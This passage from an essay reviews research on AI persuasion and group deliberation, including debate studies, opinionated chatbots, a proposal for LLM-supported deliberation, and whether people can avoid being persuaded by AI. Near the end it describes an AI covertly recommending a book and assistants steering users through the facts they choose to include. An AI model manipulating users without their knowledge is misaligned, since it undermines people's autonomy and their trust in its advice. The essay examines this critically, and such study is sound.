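Listeners can also take an AI's arguments to other people, who may know things the AI left out. Carro and colleagues had people read a debate and then discuss it for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator. Reading the debate raised their accuracy from 52 to 63 percent, though this gain was not statistically certain. After the discussion, their accuracy was 62 percent.

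This is disappointing for the argumentative theory, which predicts that discussion among people who disagree will help. But everyone in a group had read the same debate, so they may have had few new arguments to offer one another. The questions were also not demonstrable problems, so a member with the right answer might not have been able to prove it.

Majority voting did slightly better than individual judgment. When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate judgments by majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43 to 63 percent after the debate. When they gave confident judges more weight, it rose from 46 to 65 percent. They calculated these votes from answers they already had, rather than asking new groups to vote. Simple arithmetic can explain voting's small lead, because if three people each have a 61 percent chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, their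 majority will be right about 66 percent of the time.

An AI can also affect a discussion it takes no part in. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people talked about an issue with one of three kinds of chatbot and then discussed it online with another person. Those whose chatbot had opposed their view trusted it less and thought worse of the conversation, but changed their opinions the most. Those whose chatbot had reinforced their view agreed more with the other person.

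This suggests that hearing the other side before a discussion would help people reconsider, but that they might not choose to hear it, because they liked the opposing chatbot less. We can't tell from the size of the change whether anyone's opinion became more accurate.

de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, base a proposal on Mercier and Sperber's theory. They suggest that people first work out a position alone, so that they have a view of their own to defend. They then use an AI system to express it more clearly, and afterwards have the system raise the objections that others are likely to make. Only then do they meet as a group, where the members rather than the AI judge the arguments.

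The order matters because myside bias helps a group only if its members favour different sides. If five people each bring three arguments to a meeting, the group may have as many as fifteen to examine if they thought of them separately, but only three if they all asked the same chatbot first. de Jong and colleagues also argue against making the AI the group's critic, because it has no real stake in the outcome and people may defer to it. Their earlier research found that fewer group members have to agree before others conform if one of those who agree is an AI.

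Nobody has yet tested the full procedure, and its second step could do harm. De Jong and colleagues want the AI to affirm people's positions a little before criticising them, but people who enter a discussion with a more polished case may be less willing to give it up. Myside bias already makes people strongly committed to their positions, so the independent thinking and the prepared objections are probably the most useful parts.

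### Declining the conversation

The simplest defence is to close the chat window. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that this will limit the influence of AI for the foreseeable future. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. In most experiments, researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot, whereas a campaign has to compete for people's attention before it can persuade them.

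Researchers at Yale placed a Facebook advertisement that offered people a dollar to talk about politics with an AI, according to a summary of the August 2026 *Science* feature "Powers of persuasion" by the Chinese outlet Huxiu (*AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没*, 2026). The advertisement reached 8,000 people, and 73 of them, or 0.9 percent, held a conversation of at least two turns.

If each of those 73 conversations changed somebody's opinion by 10 points, about the average in the largest experiments, the total change would be 730 points. An ordinary advertisement shown to the same 8,000 people would match that by moving each of them only 0.09 points. A persuader that hardly anyone talks to can therefore be much better than an advertisement at persuading each person without having more influence overall.

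Cost estimates support a milder version of Simon's case. He cites Zhongren Chen and colleagues, who estimate that persuading one voter with an AI system costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Campaigns would save between about a quarter and a half. That saving could be well worth having, but it is far smaller than we would expect given that AI systems can write arguments for almost nothing.

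People who do start talking may not stay long. Moody notes in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* that the experiments with debaters and canvassers took an average of 14 minutes, which is probably more than most of us give to an opposing view. The few who agree to talk may also be unusually curious or undecided, in which case experiments on paid volunteers could overestimate or underestimate how much they would change their minds.

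Simon's argument is strongest for persuaders that have to approach strangers and much weaker for an assistant that people already consult. Someone who asks an assistant which phone to buy or what a new tax would do has already given it her attention, and she isn't expecting a sales pitch. Of the 407 people in the flood-barrier experiment, 183 used AI chatbots every day and another 144 every week, and nobody had to buy an advertisement to get them to start. They came from an online research panel, so they probably use chatbots more than the public does.

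The *Science* feature also describes an experiment in which an AI quietly recommended one of two books, and 68 percent of people chose it. If half would have chosen that book anyway, the recommendation changed about 18 in every 100 choices. Choosing a book matters little, and people may be easier to sway when they have no strong preference. But a company could make such recommendations in millions of conversations without recruiting anyone.

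Persuasion of this kind is hard to decline, because the listener doesn't know that it is happening. She can stop using the assistant, but then she loses its good advice too. She can also limit what she asks it, for example by asking what a ballot measure would do but not how to vote on it. This protects her only partly, because the assistant still chooses which facts to include.

People who decline to listen also miss arguments that would have helped them. Conversations with GPT-4 Turbo led many believers in conspiracy theories to doubt them, but these believers had agreed to take part in a study and were paid for it. Outside the study, people who would benefit just as much from hearing the other side can scroll past it as easily as they scroll past propaganda.
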